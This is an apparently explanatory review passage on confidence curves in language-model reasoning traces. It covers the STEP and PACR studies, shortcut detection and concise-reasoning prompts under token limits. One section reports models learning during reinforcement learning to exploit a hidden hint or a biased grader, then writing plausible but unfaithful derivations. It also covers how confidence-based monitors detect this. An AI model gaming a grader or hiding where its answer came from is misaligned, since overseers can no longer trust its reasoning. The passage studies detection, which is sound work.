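Similar average curves also don't show that individual traces are alike. Suppose every correct trace has a confidence of 0.5 at its midpoint, while half the wrong traces are at 0.1 and half are at 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, so their curves meet there, but any trace at 0.1 or 0.9 is certain to be wrong. To find out whether a curve can identify mistakes, a researcher has to score each trace and check how well the scores separate correct traces from wrong ones.

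### Scoring each trace

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, did this with two ordinary chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The models answered multiple-choice questions on school science, academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. They wrote one short statement per line, usually fewer than ten in all. After each line, the researchers added "Final Answer:" and read the probability of the option that the model eventually chose. A trace's score is the average of these probabilities:

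$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the reading after line $i$ and $T$ is the number of lines. Given one right and one wrong trace, the right one had the higher score 75% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Counting only how often the eventual answer was in the lead, and ignoring by how much, gave 65% to 87%. On average, right traces had higher confidence throughout, and the gap widened towards the end.

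Yu and colleagues also compared their score with standard measures of uncertainty, which scored near chance, at 48% to 59%. But those measures cover every token the model wrote, including its explanation, so the comparison is a weak test of whether the path adds information beyond the final confidence.

Yu and colleagues also tried giving later lines more weight, using $w_i = e^{\beta i/T}$. For Llama-3, the score improved as $\beta$ rose to between 5 and 10, then stayed level. In a trace of five lines, $\beta = 10$ puts 86% of the weight on the last line, so a single late reading seems to do about as well as the whole curve. Weighting improved the score by less than one percentage point over the plain average on every benchmark. Yu and colleagues think the score stops improving because the model becomes nearly certain of its answer at the very end, even when it is wrong.

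The score may also separate easy questions from hard ones instead of good reasoning from bad. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with 90% of traces right and every trace scoring 0.9, and half are hard, with 50% of traces right and every trace scoring 0.5. The score then can't distinguish a right trace from a wrong one on the same question. Yet across all the questions, a right trace scores higher than a wrong one 74% of the time, if ties count as half. Yu and colleagues sampled one trace per question and took their first reading after the first line, so their results can't rule this out. Sampling several traces per question would let a researcher test for it by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

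This is still useful to someone who only wants to know which answers to double-check, since they don't care whether a low score comes from the question or the reasoning. But this is weaker evidence that the shape of the curve reveals a mistake as the model makes it.

### Following the correct answer

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, used the answer key and followed the correct answer. After every step they added a cue with an open box and measured how much the step had changed the log-probability of that answer:

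$$C_k = \ln p_k - \ln p_{k-1}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the correct answer after step $k$. Traces from models such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and gpt-oss-20b had a larger share of steps with positive $C_k$ when the final answer was correct.

Much of this difference follows from the choice of curve. The gains in a trace add up to $\ln p_T - \ln p_0$, where $T$ is the last step, so their sum depends only on where the curve starts and ends. In the example about minutes, the gains for the correct answer, 5,040, add up to −3.7, and only one of the four is positive. The gains for the model's own answer, 4,920, add up to 3.9, and all four are positive. A trace that ends on a wrong answer will usually have a low total for the correct one, so the correct answer's curve tends to have fewer rising steps.

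Two further comparisons avoid this problem because they use only traces with right answers. GPT-5 sorted these traces into sound and flawed reasoning, and the sound ones had a larger share of rising steps. GPT-5 also judged which of two steps from the same trace was more important, and it chose the step with the larger gain significantly more often than chance. In one case, the step that introduced Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its roots, had a gain of 4.83, far more than the routine algebra around it. These results suggest that the curve can give some information about the quality of the reasoning, although they rely on another model's judgement.

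Yoon and colleagues also prove that a step sampled from the model with knowledge of the correct answer will, on average, raise that answer's log-probability or leave it unchanged. With $y$ for the answer, $h$ for the next step and $H$ for the question and the earlier steps, the average gain is

$$\mathbb{E}[C_k] = D_{KL}\big(\pi(h \mid y, H)\,\|\,\pi(h \mid H)\big) \geq 0$$

The right-hand side measures how much the probabilities of the model's next steps change when conditioned on the answer, and it can't be negative. The proof doesn't require $y$ to be correct. If a chain of thought leads towards 4,920, the formula predicts rising confidence in 4,920. The proof therefore explains the rise that Welch and colleagues saw in wrong traces just as well as the rise in correct ones. It also assumes that the probability read with the cue is consistent with how the model would continue without it.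 Wang and Zhu's comparison with free continuation gives reason to doubt this assumption.

A measure that needs the answer key can be used in training, where the key already determines the reward. Yoon and colleagues added a reward for rising confidence to ordinary reinforcement learning. The version that rewards each step raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 2.5 to 3.0 percentage points over training without the added reward. For the two Qwen2.5-Math models, most of the gain came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and their averages on the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 and 0.4 points. Qwen3-4B gained 2.1 points on those four benchmarks, so the evidence for a general benefit comes mainly from that model.

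### Early confidence as a sign of a shortcut

A curve can also be suspicious because it is high too early. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, looked for traces in which a model takes its answer from a shortcut and then writes a plausible derivation. They set up three kinds of shortcut for mathematics problems:

- An explicit hint, like Lewis-Lim and colleagues' remark about a Stanford professor.
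- A hidden hint, in which the number of the question is also its answer. The model learns to use this during reinforcement learning.
- A biased grader, which accepts any number divisible by 5 during training, as well as the correct answer.

The researchers counted a trace as a shortcut if its answer passed with the hint or bias in place and failed without it. They measured confidence after each reasoning step and scored each trace by the area under the resulting curve. The table shows how often a shortcut trace from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored higher than a faithful one.

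| Confidence measure | Explicit hint | Hidden hint | Biased grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 75% | 95% | 10% |
| Agreement among eight early answers | 70% | 92% | 94% |
| Entropy of the first answer token (low = confident) | 78% | 87% | 90% |

The 10% score is the clearest example of how the two curves differ. With a hint, the shortcut leads to the correct answer, so a curve for that answer rises early. With the biased grader, the shortcut leads to a wrong number divisible by 5. The model commits to that number early, while the probability of the correct answer stays low. The score is still informative because 10% is far from chance, but it is far from chance in the wrong direction. The two measures that don't depend on the answer key avoid this reversal.

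Zhang and colleagues prefer the entropy measure because it needs only one reading per step, which made it more than ten times as fast as sampling eight answers. It also detected shortcuts better than GPT-4o did when given only the text. It was less reliable on programming tasks, scoring 64% to 77%, possibly because those answers are longer and their first token is less informative about the rest.

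These results are compatible with *STEP*, where high confidence throughout the trace was a good sign. The shortcut answers in the two hint settings were correct, so high early confidence could accompany a correct answer in both studies. Zhang and colleagues' score detects where the answer came from. It works partly because they kept only challenging mathematics questions. On an easy question, a model may be confident from the first line because it knows the answer, as DeepSeek-R1 often was on MMLU-Redux. A monitor that treated every early rise as a shortcut would flag many of those traces.

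Only *STEP*, then, clearly disagrees with Feng and colleagues about whether confidence in the model's own answer separates right answers from wrong ones. *PACR* tracks a different curve, and early confidence in a shortcut is a separate question. Even the disagreement with *STEP* may reflect different material, since one study used short explanations by chat models and the other used long traces by reasoning models. Feng and colleagues showed average curves but did not score individual traces. Yu and colleagues did score them, without controlling for the question. Until someone scores individual long reasoning traces while controlling for the question, a high final reading is better evidence that the model has an answer than that the answer is right. The same applies to DEER and other confidence-based early-exit methods.

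### Faster progress or an earlier stop?

A curve plotted against the share of the trace can't show how fast a model reasons. If two traces both settle on an answer after 400 tokens, but one is 800 tokens long and the other 1,600, the first settles at 50% and the second at 25%. The second looks faster, although both took the same number of tokens to settle.

Feng and colleagues found that the shorter half of a model's traces on a question was more accurate than the longer half, even after cutting both by the same percentage. This doesn't show that asking for shorter traces would improve accuracy, because a model may write less when an attempt is going well.

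Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) addressed this question in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* by comparing two runs on the same question after the same number of tokens. Qwen3-14B answered 198 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro. In one run, the prompt announced a token limit and asked for concise reasoning. In the other, the prompt mentioned no limit. They stopped both runs at that limit and read an early answer from each, or used the run's own answer if it had already finished.

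The prompt shortened traces by a geometric mean of 12% to 17%, though the reduction in total tokens may differ. Trace length barely depended on the stated limit. As the limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median length on GPQA-Diamond rose only from 3,741 to 3,925.

Accuracy at the same token limit changed little. On GPQA-Diamond the differences ranged from −0.5 to +1.3 percentage points, and on MMLU-Pro from −0.9 to +2.0. Only the 2.0-point gain, at 512 tokens, was clearly above zero. So this prompt made the model write less without consistently helping it reach the correct answer in fewer tokens.

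#### Separating the two effects

A gain in accuracy at a fixed token limit can come entirely from stopping sooner. Suppose that after 512 tokens, 20 of 100 ordinary runs have finished, 18 of them with right answers, and half of the early answers from the other 80 are right, for a total of 58. If an instruction gets 40 runs to finish, 36 of them with right answers, and half of the early answers from the other 60 are right, the total rises by eight to 66, even though the early answers from unfinished runs are no more accurate than before.

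Carlon and colleagues therefore also compared pairs in which both runs were unfinished. They did this for another instruction, which asked the model to be concise and to give priority to an early usable answer. With eight runs per MMLU-Pro question, the results at 512 tokens were:

| | Ordinary prompt | Early-answer instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of the full reasoning | 1,083 tokens | 679 tokens |
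| Finished by 512 tokens with the right answer | 18.2% | 31.9% |
| Accuracy at 512 tokens | 59.7% | 63.5% |

The many additional runs that finished in time don't account for the whole gain. In the 2,476 pairs where both runs were still going, the instruction raised accuracy by 2.7 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.0). The researchers read predicted answers from both runs using the ordinary prompt, so this difference came from the text the model had written. This is the study's best evidence that an instruction can make a model progress faster.

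Carlon and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction affects which runs are still unfinished, so these pairs are no longer a random sample of the questions. The advantage also seems short-lived. At 2,048 tokens, overall accuracy was only 1.0 point higher, and the interval included zero. Telling the model the exact limit made no clear difference, so the benefit probably came from the request for an early answer.

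#### Low and high effort

Carlon and colleagues also let gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b finish at low or medium effort, then cut a high-effort run on the same question to the same length. Answers from the lower-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than those from the truncated high-effort runs.

This doesn't mean that the models reason better with less effort. The comparison ends where the lower-effort run stops. By then, that run has usually reached a conclusion, while the high-effort run may still be in the middle of a calculation. With a fixed limit of 512 tokens instead, most of the advantage came from lower-effort runs that had already finished. Among unfinished runs, the differences were smaller and went in both directions.

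Lower effort is therefore useful mainly under a tight deadline, since high effort can reach higher accuracy when it has time to finish. Stopping early also doesn't make the probabilities more trustworthy. Carlon and colleagues found that when an early answer was wrong, the model had often still put most of the probability on it.
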